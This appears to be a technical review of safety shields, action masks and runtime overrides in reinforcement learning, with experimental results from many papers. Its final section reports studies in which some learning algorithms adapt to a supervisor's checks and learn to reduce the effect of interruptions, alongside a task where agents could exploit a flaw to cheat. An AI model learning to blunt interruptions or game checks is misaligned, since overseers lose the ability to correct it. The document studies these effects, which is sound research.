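An online version learns from new journeys but updates only between them. If it updated during a journey, a policy could gain permission to cross at A on journeys to A and at C on journeys to C, which would bring back the 4%.

The table gives two of the 36 combinations of environment, agent and limit that Heck and colleagues tested, both with an agent that ignored safety. The additive δ-shield allows a fixed increase in risk, because the original formula permits no risk wherever a risk-free policy exists.

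| Shield | Drone delivery, limit 20%: risk | Actions allowed | Power management, limit 5%: risk | Actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% | 47.9% | 100% |
| Classical | 0% | 20.7% | 0% | 77.1% |
| Additive δ-shield | 24.0% | 100% | 47.9% | 100% |
| Built from logs | 20.0% | 65.6% | 5.0% | 84.8% |
| Built online | 16.0% | 53.8% | 4.7% | 83.9% |
| Built from logs, without memory | 5.4% | 23.9% | 4.4% | 84.4% |

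The additive δ-shield exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations, and in several it changed nothing. The optimistic shield had no advantage over it, and the pessimistic shield was too restrictive. The shields built from logs or online were usually the most permissive of those that kept to the limit. These environments were all small simulations with an exactly known model, which developers of a street robot don't have.

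### When the model's probabilities are estimates

Suppose developers watch 100 fast crossings at junction A and count 10 failures. Their best estimate of the risk is 10%, which gives a total failure rate of 2% and just meets the limit. But a standard 95% confidence interval for the risk runs from about 4.9% to 17.6%, and at the upper end the total failure rate would be 3.5%, above the limit.

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) build a shield that assumes the worst probabilities within such intervals. It would block the fast crossing at A until more data narrowed the interval. The shielded policy stays within the risk limit if the true probabilities lie inside all the intervals. The experiments set the confidence for that condition at 95% for the whole model.

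The shield also uses a *violation budget*, the amount of risk the agent may still take. Before each step, the agent declares how much of the budget it assigns to each possible next state. At the start of a journey, it could assign 10% to A and nothing to C, which uses $0.20 \times 0.10 = 2\%$. It may then cross at once at A but must wait at C. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, their shield is safe and a safe policy loses almost no reward under it. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the declared budgets give the shield information about what the agent plans for the journeys it isn't making. An ordinary frozen policy doesn't produce such budgets, so developers who wanted to patch one this way would have to add them.

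In tests on variants of three simulated tasks, including Pacman, shields that used best estimates frequently broke the safety threshold when they had small or moderate amounts of data. The robust shields met the threshold but earned lower rewards at first. With very little data, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the threshold. The proof is better evidence of safety than these test results, because each evaluation used only 15 episodes, and a policy that fails 10% of the time has about a one in five chance of completing 15 episodes without a failure.

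The proof assumes that developers either know in advance which outcomes are possible, or know a minimum probability for every possible outcome, so that enough samples would almost certainly reveal each one. Data alone can't supply this knowledge. For example, no number of safe crossings proves that a robot can't slip on a certain paving stone.

Collecting this data outside a simulator can be dangerous. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) let the agent learn its policy and the shield's model at the same time. They assume the possible outcomes of each action are known but their probabilities are not. The agent counts how often each outcome occurs, and every 1,000 episodes the program recalculates the shield. In its standard setting, the shield allows an action if the agent could then stay safe for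 100 steps with at least 95% probability. If no action qualifies, it allows the safest action and any that are nearly as safe.

This design does not guarantee safety over the whole run. The shield keeps no record of past risks, and on 5% of training steps the agent explores by choosing randomly from all actions, including blocked ones. Brorholt and colleagues found that without this exception, an overcautious shield could stop the agent from ever discovering that an action was safe. On an aircraft-avoidance task, where the shield could mostly do no better than allow the least dangerous actions, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes.

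How far ahead the shield looks can matter even more. In one task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, and follows it for 100 steps. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the risky road, where it was too late for the shield to help, and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe, as many as with no shield. With a lookahead of 100 steps or more, no episodes were unsafe.

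Each recalculation also changes which actions are available and therefore which states the agent visits. In three of the five environments, rewards dropped after updates, then recovered as the policy adapted. A frozen policy can't adapt, so developers who update its shield should retest the policy and shield together.

### When the agent misreads its surroundings

A shield can permit an unsafe action if its estimate of the state is wrong. If a delivery robot's camera reports a red light as green, a shield that relies on the same camera will let the robot cross.

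Scarbro and Mangal start with an ordinary shield for an agent with perfect perception. Their system tracks how likely each state is, given everything the agent has observed and done. Because the camera's error rates for each state come from limited data, the system uses ranges of probabilities. It allows an action only if, for every estimate within those ranges, the probability that the ordinary shield would allow it is at least $\beta$.

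Their worked example translates easily to a traffic light. Before looking, the robot has a 40% to 60% chance of facing a green light. Its camera reports "green" for 70% to 90% of green lights and for 20% to 40% of red ones. After a report of "green", the lowest possible chance that the light really is green is

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.7}{0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.4} \approx 0.54$$

and the highest is 0.87. With $\beta = 0.6$, the shield blocks the crossing. A shield that used the middle of each range would put the chance at 0.73 and let the robot go.

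The guarantee weakens quickly with time. If an allowed action keeps the system safe with probability at least $\gamma$ when the state is known, the chance of staying safe for $H$ steps is at least $(\beta\gamma)^H$. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0.95$, this lower bound is 36% over 20 steps and less than 1% over 100. The guarantee also requires an exact model of how actions change the state, and the real error rates must stay within the estimated ranges after deployment.

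Scarbro and Mangal trained their controllers without a shield and added one afterwards, so their experiments test shields as patches. The table covers two simulated tasks and shows each shield at the setting that produced the fewest failures in 200 runs. "Stuck" means the shield blocked every action.

| Task | How the shield treats uncertainty | Failed | Stuck | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
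| Taxiing an aircraft | Ranges of probabilities | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| | Single estimates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| Avoiding obstacles | Ranges of probabilities | 5.5% | 80.5% | 14% |
| | Single estimates | 16% | 52.5% | 31.5% |
| | Only which states are possible | 1% | 99% | 0% |

An ordinary shield never blocks every action, because every state in the winning region has at least one safe action. But an agent that can't tell two states apart may have no action that is safe in both. For example, if an aircraft could be left or right of the centre line, steering right is safe in one case and dangerous in the other. The obstacle task has 50 states but only three possible observations, which makes such conflicts common. In a pole-balancing task where the observations nearly identified the state, the shields performed almost equally well and never blocked every action.

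Using ranges also takes much more computation. In the taxiing task, one decision took 83 milliseconds on average with ranges, compared with about 9 microseconds with single estimates. The method was impractical for the two larger tasks, which had only 82 and 344 states.

### Can a shield learn from past mistakes?

The simplest learned shield is a list of actions that led to disaster, each paired with the state in which it was taken. In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects: Never Repeat the Same Mistake* (2022), Shperberg, Liu and Stone store these pairs in a database and forbid agents to repeat them. Several agents can share the database, so each can avoid mistakes that the others have made.

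Whether such a list covers similar new states depends on how the developers describe a state. If the description includes the robot's position, a ban added after a crash at one bus shelter does not prevent a crash at the next. If it contains only "glass ahead", the ban covers every glass surface the robot recognizes, but it may also block harmless manoeuvres near windows. Neither version prevents crashes into glass that the sensors miss.

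Later shields that learn from data have mostly avoided relying on resemblance. The shields that Heck and colleagues build from logs start by allowing only the safest actions and add permissions as evidence comes in. They stay cautious in an unfamiliar state, where a list of past disasters would permit everything, so the robot is more likely to halt there than to crash. Heck and colleagues also tried letting a permission from one journey apply whenever the robot returns to the same state, whatever happened before. This worked about as well as the full version in the power-management case above, but in the drone case it reduced the share of allowed actions from 65.6% to 23.9%.

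In Brorholt and colleagues' design, the program estimates the probabilities for each state and action separately, so a crash at one glass door doesn't change the estimate for another. But the program also has information about which states lead to which others, so it can block earlier actions that would take the agent towards the first door. This can make the agent stick too closely to familiar routes. In the aircraft task, the shield kept the agent on an imperfect route with well-known risks, even though an unexplored alternative might have been safer.

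Some methods try to learn resemblance directly. According to Heck and colleagues, Bethell and colleagues (2025) train a neural network to represent safe and unsafe state-action pairs differently. Such a network could recognize a new glass door as dangerous, but proving safety would require a guarantee that it is accurate on doors it has never encountered. Without that guarantee, it could make errors like that of the learned safety filter in the previous section, which predicted that a car would jump out of a forbidden region.

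### What a sound shield can still displace

Even a shield that works perfectly prevents only the failures in its specification, and other problems can get worse. In one of Brorholt and colleagues' tasks, an agent earns rewards by visiting checkpoints close to a gravity well. Without a shield, the trained agent earned 30.4 points on average, but 99.2% of its episodes were unsafe. With a shield calculated from the true probabilities, it earned 19.9 points and 4.5% of episodes were unsafe. With the adaptive shield, about 4% were unsafe, but the agent earned only 8.3 points. The first loss of reward looks reasonable given how much safer the agent became. Most of the second loss came from the shield's uncertainty about the model and added almost no safety.

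Under a specification that mentions only collisions, a robot that never moves is perfectly safe. In Scarbro and Mangal's refuelling task, a shield that used single estimates prevented every failure in 200 runs at its safest setting, but 84% of the runs got stuck. A simpler shield that used only the current observation, with a looser threshold, never got stuck. It failed in 3% of runs and completed the other 97% safely. Which shield is better depends on how bad a failure would be and on whether the robot can stop safely, as it usually can on a pavement but not on a level crossing.

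Developers can partly protect against standstill by adding a deadline to the specification. "The robot arrives within 40 minutes" is a safety rule because a violation is certain once 40 minutes have passed. "The robot eventually arrives" isn't one, because a robot that hasn't arrived yet might still arrive later. But a classical shield can enforce a deadline only if the robot can meet it under every condition the model allows, including the worst traffic.

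A shield doesn't protect against harms that nobody specified. If the developers of the water tank had left out the three-second rule, the shield would still have kept the water at a safe level, but the policy could have worn out the valve by switching it every second. Similarly, a shield that only stops a delivery robot from hitting glass would allow it to swerve towards a pedestrian.

A limit on total risk also does not determine who bears it. At the two junctions, a shield can meet the 2% limit by making robots wait at C and letting them cross immediately at A, even if A is outside a school.

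## What happens when a mask or shield is removed?

Developers may have to run a policy without its mask or shield, for example because a sensor fails or because the mask relies on information that exists only in a simulator. If they added the mask to a frozen policy, removing it restores the original policy, including its failure. A policy trained with the mask has no earlier unmasked behaviour to return to, and without the mask it can do much worse than a policy that never had one. Most removal experiments test policies that were trained with a mask or shield.

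### What a policy learns behind a mask

A policy network usually gives each action a raw score, called a *logit*. A function called softmax turns the logits $l_1, l_2, \dots$ into probabilities:

$$\pi(a_i \mid s) = \frac{e^{l_i}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}$$

Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, work through an example with four actions. Each has a logit of 1 and therefore a probability of 0.25. Suppose the agent picks the first action and receives a reward of 1. The policy gradient, which tells the training algorithm how to adjust the logits, is then

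$$(0.75,\ -0.25,\ -0.25,\ -0.25)$$

The first action becomes more likely and the others less likely. Now suppose the third action is forbidden. The mask replaces its logit with a huge negative number before the softmax, so its probability is practically zero and the other three get a third each. The gradient becomes

$$(0.67,\ -0.33,\ 0,\ -0.33)$$

When a mask forbids an action in a state, the gradient for that action's logit is zero, so training in that state neither raises nor lowers the logit. The agent never tries the action there, and success with another action doesn't reduce its logit. Huang and Ontañón prove that this is still a correct policy gradient, but it is the gradient of the *masked* policy, so training improves how the policy performs with the mask in place.

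Suppose training continues until the logits are 3, 0, 1 and 0. With the mask on, the agent picks the first action 91% of the time. With the mask off, this drops to 81%, and the agent picks the forbidden action 11% of the time. The forbidden action is now more likely than the two permitted actions whose logits training has lowered, which get 4% each.

In a real network, the forbidden action's logit also drifts because it depends on weights that training adjusts in other states. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) measured this in Craftax, a survival game in which the action "descend" works only on a staircase. In states where "descend" was invalid, agents trained with a mask gave it a probability of roughly 30% to 50% before the mask was applied. Training had taught them that descending is useful, but not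 where it is possible.

A shield that removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses has the same effect on the gradient. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists as a benefit that a shielded agent can concentrate on its task instead of learning by trial and error to avoid an adversary. This speeds up training, but the agent may never learn to avoid the adversary by itself.

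*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) suggests that developers may discard a shield once the agent has learned an optimal policy, but recommends keeping it when the policy has no safety guarantee. However, a policy can be optimal among the permitted actions and still assign a high probability to a forbidden one.

### Removal tests

Huang and Ontañón trained agents with a mask and then ran them without it. The agents played a small strategy game in which they directed a worker to harvest resources. The mask stopped them from giving orders to empty squares or to units they couldn't command.

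| Map | Return with mask | Return without mask | Orders to invalid units per game, without mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 33.5 | 64 |
| 10 × 10 | 40 | 25.9 | 129 |
| 16 × 16 | 40 | 17.3 | 165 |
| 24 × 24 | 40 | 17.4 | 150 |

Agents appeared to do equally well on every map with the mask on, but those on the larger maps lost more than half their return when it was removed. They had still learned something about which units they could command. On the largest map, usually only two of the 576 squares hold such a unit, so random orders would go to one about 0.3% of the time. Based on the limit of 200 steps per game, roughly a quarter of the agent's orders did.

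Huang and Ontañón read the result as fairly encouraging because these agents did much better without the mask than agents that had trained with penalties for invalid orders instead. This holds on the three larger maps, where no penalty setting averaged more than one point, but on the smallest map a well-chosen penalty reached the full 40. An invalid order in this game also mostly just wastes a step. If the mask had been stopping a robot from driving into traffic, one invalid choice could have caused a crash.

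In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test on a two-player version of Snake. Their shield calculates the risk of a collision over the next few moves and blocks any move whose risk exceeds a threshold. They chose rewards that encouraged the agent to cut off its opponent, which requires getting dangerously close. Two of the four agents also lost 100 points for each action the shield blocked. Each trained agent then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a strict one.

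| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, 1% threshold | 698 | 906 |
| Shield, 1% threshold, with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Shield, 50% threshold, with penalties | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The agents lost only when the opponent finished its apples first, never by colliding. Without the shield, the agent that had never trained with one was clearly the best. The gap of 172 wins is far too large to be due to luck in the games, but the table appears to describe one trained policy per row, and another training run might give a different gap.

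Only the top row shows a shield added as a patch to a finished policy. Adding it raised wins from 870 to 913. The drop to 698 applies only to a policy trained with the shield.

The penalties helped, but the agent trained with a shield still did worse than the one trained without it. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalties made the danger harder to learn. An unshielded agent crashes immediately after a fatal move, while the shield penalizes moves that might lead to a crash several steps later, so the link between move and crash is weaker. They conclude that developers should keep the shield on after training.

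### When dependence develops

Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents, with ten random seeds for each setup, and tested them with and without the override. The top row of the table shows the spacecraft result from the first section, which is one of the worst cases. The other rows show more of their docking experiments, all with the same learning algorithm. One type of override simulates a backup controller to check whether it could still keep the spacecraft safe, while the other compares the spacecraft's state with a safe region defined in advance.

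| Docking task | Override's check | Penalty when it intervenes | Success with override | Success without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D | Simulation | No | 92% | 34% |
| 2D | Simulation | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| 2D | Safe region | No | 85% | 83% |
| 2D | Safe region | Yes | 88% | 89% |
| 3D | Simulation | No | 50% | 44% |
| 3D | Simulation | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Penalties reduced dependence in the 2D task with the simulated check, and in the 3D task they also helped the agents learn to dock at all. Changing the type of override mattered at least as much.

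The success rate in the third row misleadingly suggests that the policy doesn't need its override. Without the override, these agents broke the speed limits about 155 times in an average attempt of 230 steps. The agents in the fourth row, which had trained with penalties, broke them about once in 700 steps. An attempt counts as successful if the spacecraft arrives slowly enough, so agents could speed on the way and still succeed. Developers who remove an override therefore need to count the violations it used to prevent, as well as completed tasks.

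Hamilton and colleagues also tested the safe-region override as a post-hoc patch by adding it to agents that had trained without one. Agents trained without penalties for breaking the limits docked in 47% of attempts on their own and 60% with the override. For agents trained with those penalties, the override made almost no difference (68% without it and 67% with it), since they rarely broke the limits anyway.

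A training method can also make agents depend on an override, even in an easy task. The pendulum agents mentioned earlier balanced equally well with and without the override. In another version, the training data recorded the override's corrected action as if the agent had chosen it. Those agents kept the pendulum up for the full 200 steps with the override, but for only 65 steps on average without it.

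However, agents can be trained not to depend on interventions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) describes a method that penalizes the agent for every action that triggers an intervention, and proves safety guarantees for both training and deployment. In its experiments, the agents broke few or no constraints during training, and their policies earned high returns in deployment. An overcautious intervention rule weakens the performance guarantee, which loosens the more often the rule would have interrupted the best possible policy.

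### Fading the shield out

Developers can also withdraw a shield gradually while the policy is still learning. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) compared gradual and abrupt removal on six small grid tasks in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings. They kept the shield fully on for the first 1,000 training episodes, then either switched it off at once or applied it with a probability that fell gradually from one to zero. The table gives the average number of episodes with a safety violation, out of 5,000, across the six tasks.

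| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Faded out | 27 | 5 |
| Kept on | 0 | 0 |

Fading the shield out gradually during training left violations in 0.1% of episodes after training, compared with 10% when the shield was switched off suddenly. As the shield fades, the agent occasionally takes an action that the shield would have blocked and is penalized, so training finally produces a gradient for that action. The shield still prevents most of the accidents during this period.

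Even when the shield was switched off suddenly, Carr and colleagues' agents committed half as many violations as agents trained without one. In Snake, however, the agents trained with a shield did worse than the one trained without. A likely reason is that Carr and colleagues' agents kept learning after the switch-off, while the Snake agents had no chance to adapt.

Fading can't help a frozen policy, which learns nothing from the forbidden actions it takes while the mask is off. An agent that can learn must still commit some violations during fading to learn what to avoid. Twenty-seven crashes are harmless in a simulator, but would be unacceptable for delivery robots. Fading's success also depends on how often the forbidden actions go wrong. In one of the six tasks, the shield blocked moves with only a tiny chance of collision, so an agent without the shield rarely collided when it made them.

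### Why not train without a mask?

Developers could avoid dependence on a mask by training without one and penalizing bad actions. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) tried penalties of up to 1,000 points for safety violations. Larger penalties made the agents safer but didn't guarantee safety. Zabounidis and colleagues identify a different problem, which they call *valid action suppression*, in which an agent that learns to avoid an action where it is invalid can also learn to avoid it where it is needed.

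Suppose a delivery robot spends its early training on streets where crossing is never allowed. Each attempt to cross goes badly, so training lowers the logit for "cross". The logit also falls for junctions with a green light, which the robot has not reached yet, because the network uses many of the same weights there. By the time the robot reaches one, it hardly ever tries to cross.

Zabounidis and colleagues prove a bound for this effect. Let $s^*$ be a state where action $a$ is valid but which the agent has not visited, and let all $n$ actions start out equally likely. After $T$ training steps,

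$$\pi_T(a \mid s^*) \le \frac{e^{-K_T}}{n}, \qquad K_T = \sum_{\tau=0}^{T-1} \kappa_\tau$$

$$\kappa_\tau = \eta\, \phi(s^*)^{\top}\, \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\pi_\tau(a \mid s)\, |A_\tau(s,a)|\, \phi(s)\right]$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and the features $\phi(s)$ are the inputs to the network's last layer in state $s$. The advantage $A_\tau(s,a)$ measures how much better or worse $a$ is than the policy's average choice in $s$. $\mathbb{E}_s$ is an average over the states the agent visits.

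The bound needs two main conditions. First, $a$ must be invalid and worse than the best valid action in every visited state, so that training pushes the logit of $a$ down. Second, $\kappa_\tau$ must be positive, which requires the features of $s^*$ to overlap with a weighted average of the features of visited states. The same kind of overlap makes a weight edit spread to other inputs.

Each step lowers the logit of $a$ at $s^*$ by $\kappa_\tau$, for a total of $K_T$. The changes to all $n$ logits sum to zero, so other logits rise to compensate, and the softmax denominator can't fall below its starting value. The probability of $a$ is therefore at most its starting value, $1/n$, multiplied by $e^{-K_T}$. With Craftax's 43 actions and $K_T = 5$, that probability is at most about one in 6,400.

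Zabounidis and colleagues describe the suppression as exponential in the number of training steps, but the bound only shows that it is exponential in $K_T$. Each step's contribution to $K_T$ contains the probability of $a$ in visited states, so further suppression slows as that probability shrinks. The proof also assumes that the features stay fixed, whereas a deep network's features change during training.

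Training algorithms often include an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping several actions likely. With a bonus of strength $\beta$ and a maximum reward of $r_{\max}$, the theorem says that the probability at $s^*$ can't settle below

$$\exp\left(-\frac{r_{\max}}{\beta(1-\gamma)}\right)$$

In practice, the floor is effectively zero. Zabounidis and colleagues used $\beta = 0.002$ and $\gamma = 0.999$ for their largest network, which gives a floor of $e^{-500{,}000}$ even if the maximum reward is only 1.

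Experiments confirm the effect. In Craftax without a mask, the probability of "descend" on a staircase fell from 2.3% to below 0.01% within 50 million frames. It stayed below 1% for more than 100 million of the billion total frames and recovered once the agent reached staircases often enough. By the end, the largest network's return was 43.9 without a mask and 45.6 with one. Suppression mainly delayed learning here, but an agent that never reached a staircase would have no way to recover.

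### Teaching the policy what the mask does

Zabounidis and colleagues propose training the network with a mask while teaching it to predict that mask. They add a small output for each action that estimates whether the action is valid in the current state. During training, the true mask provides the correct answers for these estimates and still blocks invalid actions. When the true mask is unavailable, the predictions replace it.

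This extra task also changes the features. In agents trained only with a mask, the features of states where an action was valid and those of states where it was invalid had a correlation of about 0.8 or more. With the extra task, the correlation fell to about 0.4. The best version gave more weight to errors that would change the agent's behaviour, because an error about an action the policy would never choose is harmless.

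The table shows the returns of the largest network in Craftax.

| Training | With true mask | Without true mask |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | – | 43.9 |
| Mask only | 45.6 | −0.9 |
| Mask and standard prediction training | 45.0 | 21.2 |
| Mask and weighted prediction training | 48.8 | 43.2 |

An agent that lost nine health points and achieved nothing would get a return of −0.9. The paper describes this result both as removing the mask and as using predicted masks, although these agents had no trained predictor. Part of the collapse may therefore come from a bad predicted mask. The mask-only agents also did badly without the true mask in a simpler game about walking through corridors and opening doors, where they scored between 0.1 and 0.3. With the true mask, almost every agent in that game scored between 0.9 and 1.0.

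Zabounidis and colleagues report a 2% loss from using predicted masks, comparing a score of 43.2 with the 43.9 of an agent trained without any mask. The loss is 11% when compared with the same agent using true masks. If developers know from the start that no mask will be available, the final score gives them little reason to prefer this method to ordinary unmasked training. However, the method avoids the long period of suppression, and developers can inspect and correct its predictions.

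The predictor was correct about 99% of the time, but Craftax has 43 actions, so if the errors were independent, the predicted mask would contain at least one mistake in about 35% of states. Most such mistakes would be harmless in a game, but a mistake about a safety-critical action might not be.

### Can the mask simply stay on?

If a mask or shield is always on, a policy's dependence on it may do no harm. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues argue this about their drone filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) goes further and calls it critical to use the same filter in training and deployment, because the policy learns to work with the filter and avoid unnecessary corrections. The evidence supports this as long as the filter works. In Snake, training with a shield did not measurably reduce performance when the shield stayed on, and the drone policy trained with its filter outperformed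 the one given the filter only after training.

Making sure that the filter always works is harder. Könighofer and colleagues recommend their shield only where the agent can wait, because the shield's computing time has no upper limit and the agent may reach its next decision before the shield has finished. The water-tank shield from the previous section stops protecting the tank once the environment departs from the shield's model. Zabounidis and colleagues note that information about valid actions is often easy to get in a simulator but hard to get or unavailable on a physical robot.

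Average scores would barely show the problem. Suppose the shield fails in 1% of games. The Snake agent that trained with it would win about 904 games in 1,000 instead of 906. But in the games without a shield, it would fail to win 30% of the time, compared with 13% for the agent that trained without one. The true gap could be larger if the shield tends to fail in difficult conditions, such as when glare blinds a camera. Developers who count the shield as a second layer of protection behind a competent policy may have only one layer. A reasonable precaution for a pavement robot is to have it stop whenever the shield isn't running.

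A frozen policy can also come to depend on a patch later, if training resumes. Suppose developers mask the robot's usual action at junction A, then fine-tune the policy on new journeys with the mask still on. The policy never takes the masked action at A during fine-tuning, but changes to shared weights can still alter that action's logit there. Removing the mask afterwards may therefore not restore the old policy or its 10% failure rate at the junction.

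## How do runtime overrides change what the agent does elsewhere?

A runtime override can change what the agent does elsewhere even though it doesn't directly change the policy's weights, because the policy then takes over again in a state that depends on what the override did. If the policy is still learning, an override at one junction can also change which way a robot learns to turn several streets earlier on its route.

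### Where the policy takes over again

The *simplex architecture* combines a capable but unverified controller, here the learned policy, with a simple, verified backup and a monitor that switches between them. The backup often does little more than stop the system, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). In the original design, the backup stayed in control until a person re-enabled the policy. This avoids problems after the backup takes over, but a delivery robot would remain stopped on the pavement until someone re-enabled its policy.

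Later designs return control automatically. The design in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) does so once the system is "safe and stable". *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) gives an exact rule for a simulated rover. At its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, the rover needs 20 centimetres to brake, and it must stay 20 centimetres from any obstacle, plus 1 centimetre for blind spots between its sensors. At that speed, the backup therefore takes over if the next action would bring the rover within 41 centimetres of an obstacle. The backup brakes, turns the rover to a random safe heading and drives until every obstacle is at least 81 centimetres away. The rover needs five steps to cover the extra 40 centimetres, so the policy can't trigger the backup again immediately.

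This rule guarantees room to brake, but it doesn't test whether the policy can still complete its task. The rover may now be facing away from its target, in a position it seldom reached in training. Phan and colleagues' other rule simulates the policy from the current state and returns control to the policy only if it would not trigger the backup within a set number of steps (ten for a simulated artificial pancreas). This is a better test because it includes the policy's own actions, but it detects only the failure that the backup guards against, and only if that failure would occur within those steps.

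A *smallest-correction filter*, such as the drone filter described earlier, changes the policy's action only as much as safety requires. The policy acts again at the next step, usually close to the edge of the safe region. Without the filter, it would have crossed that edge, so it may have little experience of being held there. In *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023) made a real drone follow a point that swung 1.5 metres to either side, while a filter kept the drone within 0.75 metres of the centre, so the point was at least 0.75 metres ahead of the drone at each end of the swing. Their controller was conventional, but a learned policy that had always kept up with its target would rarely have been that far behind.

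A person can override the policy when nobody can write down exactly which states are unsafe, but then no formula limits the states in which the policy resumes control. Suppose a remote operator steers a delivery robot around a parked van and returns control while the robot is still on the road. Even if each of the operator's actions was sensible, a policy trained on pavements now has to deal with oncoming cars. Unless the policy is frozen, the developers could record such handovers and train on them, as DAgger does with the states a policy reaches by itself.

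### Chattering

When a policy keeps heading for a limit and an override keeps stopping it, the system can swing back and forth, which engineers call *chattering*. Suppose a policy proposes flying a drone past its position limit, and the override pushes the drone back slightly. The policy's next proposal is safe, so the override allows it, and the drone returns to the limit. A frozen policy without memory can't learn to avoid this cycle because it responds to the same state in the same way.

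The table shows average results from the real drone flights. The standard filter minimizes only the correction at the next step. The longer-sighted filter simulates the controller's next ten commands and keeps all ten corrections small.

| | No filter | One-step filter | Ten-step filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing near the limit | – | 16.3 cm | 3.6 cm |
| Rate of change of commands | 2.6 | 30.3 | 6.2 |
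| Largest correction | – | 46 cm | 30 cm |
| Steps with a correction, of 497 | – | 76 | 194 |

The ten-step filter intervened more than twice as often, but earlier and more gently, so a developer who counted only interventions would have chosen the wrong filter. In simulation, looking ten steps ahead increased computing time by about 60%.

Chattering can also undermine the safety guarantee. The filter relies on an upper limit for the error in its model of the drone, and engineers estimate that limit from test flights. Commands that alternate rapidly may cause larger errors than those flights revealed. *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* (2024) identifies another cause of chattering in filters that use control barrier functions, which restrict how a system may approach the edge of its safe region. Such a filter becomes inactive in some states,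 and because a digital controller updates its commands only at intervals, the system may then chatter or leave the safe region.

Simplex overrides can trigger repeatedly too. Hamilton and colleagues added one to 2D docking agents trained without it or penalties, and it intervened in 269 of the 451 steps in an average attempt. Without the override, the same agents broke the limits in 132 of 261 steps, so attempts were much longer with it on.

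### Learning from actions the policy did not choose

If the policy is still learning, the override also affects its training data. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, describe this with a *Modified-Action Markov Decision Process*. It adds one function to the standard model,

$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$$

which gives the probability that the agent executes action $a$ in state $s$ when its policy is $\pi$. Without overrides, this is just $\pi(a \mid s)$. A mask, a filter, a human supervisor or a damaged motor each corresponds to a different $P_A$. The function can depend on the whole policy, so the model also covers a supervisor who inspects the network before allowing it to act.

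Many algorithms estimate the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[Q(s',a')\right]$$

They differ in which next action $a'$ they use:

- *Bellman optimality*, the objective behind Q-learning, uses the action with the highest estimated value.
- *Virtual policy value* uses the action that the policy would propose.
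- *Empirical policy value* uses the action that the agent really executes, after any override.

Without overrides, all three lead to an optimal policy. So does *reward maximization*, which compares whole policies by their total reward. Evolution strategies, for example, repeatedly vary a policy and keep what scores well.

With overrides, the objectives no longer all lead to the same behavior. Suppose a delivery robot is at a corner before junction A. The street through A takes 10 minutes if the robot crosses directly, but the override forces a detour that brings it to 13. Another street avoids A and takes 12. Q-learning assumes the robot will take the best action at A, which is to cross directly, so it chooses the first street. Virtual policy value gives the same result because the policy would propose crossing directly. Both ignore the override, since $P_A$ doesn't appear in their equations,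 and the robot takes 13 minutes instead of 12.

Empirical policy value includes the detour, so the robot takes the other street and arrives after 12 minutes. If it did reach A, it would still propose crossing directly, because this objective accounts for future overrides but not for one on the present action. The objective also sometimes has no consistent solution. Reward maximization accounts for both present and future overrides, and it also sends the robot down the 12-minute street. Under both objectives, the override at A changes the robot's choice at an earlier corner where no rule applies.

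The proof that Q-learning ignores overrides requires the agent to execute every action in every state infinitely often. A permanent block at A violates this requirement because the robot can no longer take the direct crossing. If the algorithm stores its values in a table, the old estimate of 10 minutes remains. In a neural network, training on other states or actions can change that estimate, so the robot's route is harder to predict.

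### Which agents adapted to overrides?

Langlois and Everitt tested four algorithms, including two versions of Sarsa, a standard method that learns the value of its current policy. In the first experiment, the agent could earn extra reward by exploiting a flaw in a task. A supervisor checked the agent and, if the check revealed that it would cheat, aborted the task with a three-point penalty. The second experiment tested whether agents learned to reduce the effect of a supervisor's interruptions. In the third, the agent could get a small reward by drinking whisky, which made many of its later actions random.

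The average rewards in the table follow from the rules of the first task and the policies the agents learned. An honest agent would earn 1.8.

| Algorithm | Objective | Average reward, first task | Reduced the effect of interruptions? | Drank the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Bellman optimality | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Virtual policy value | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Empirical policy value | 0.6 | Yes | No |
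| Evolution strategies | Reward maximization | 2.7 | Yes | No |

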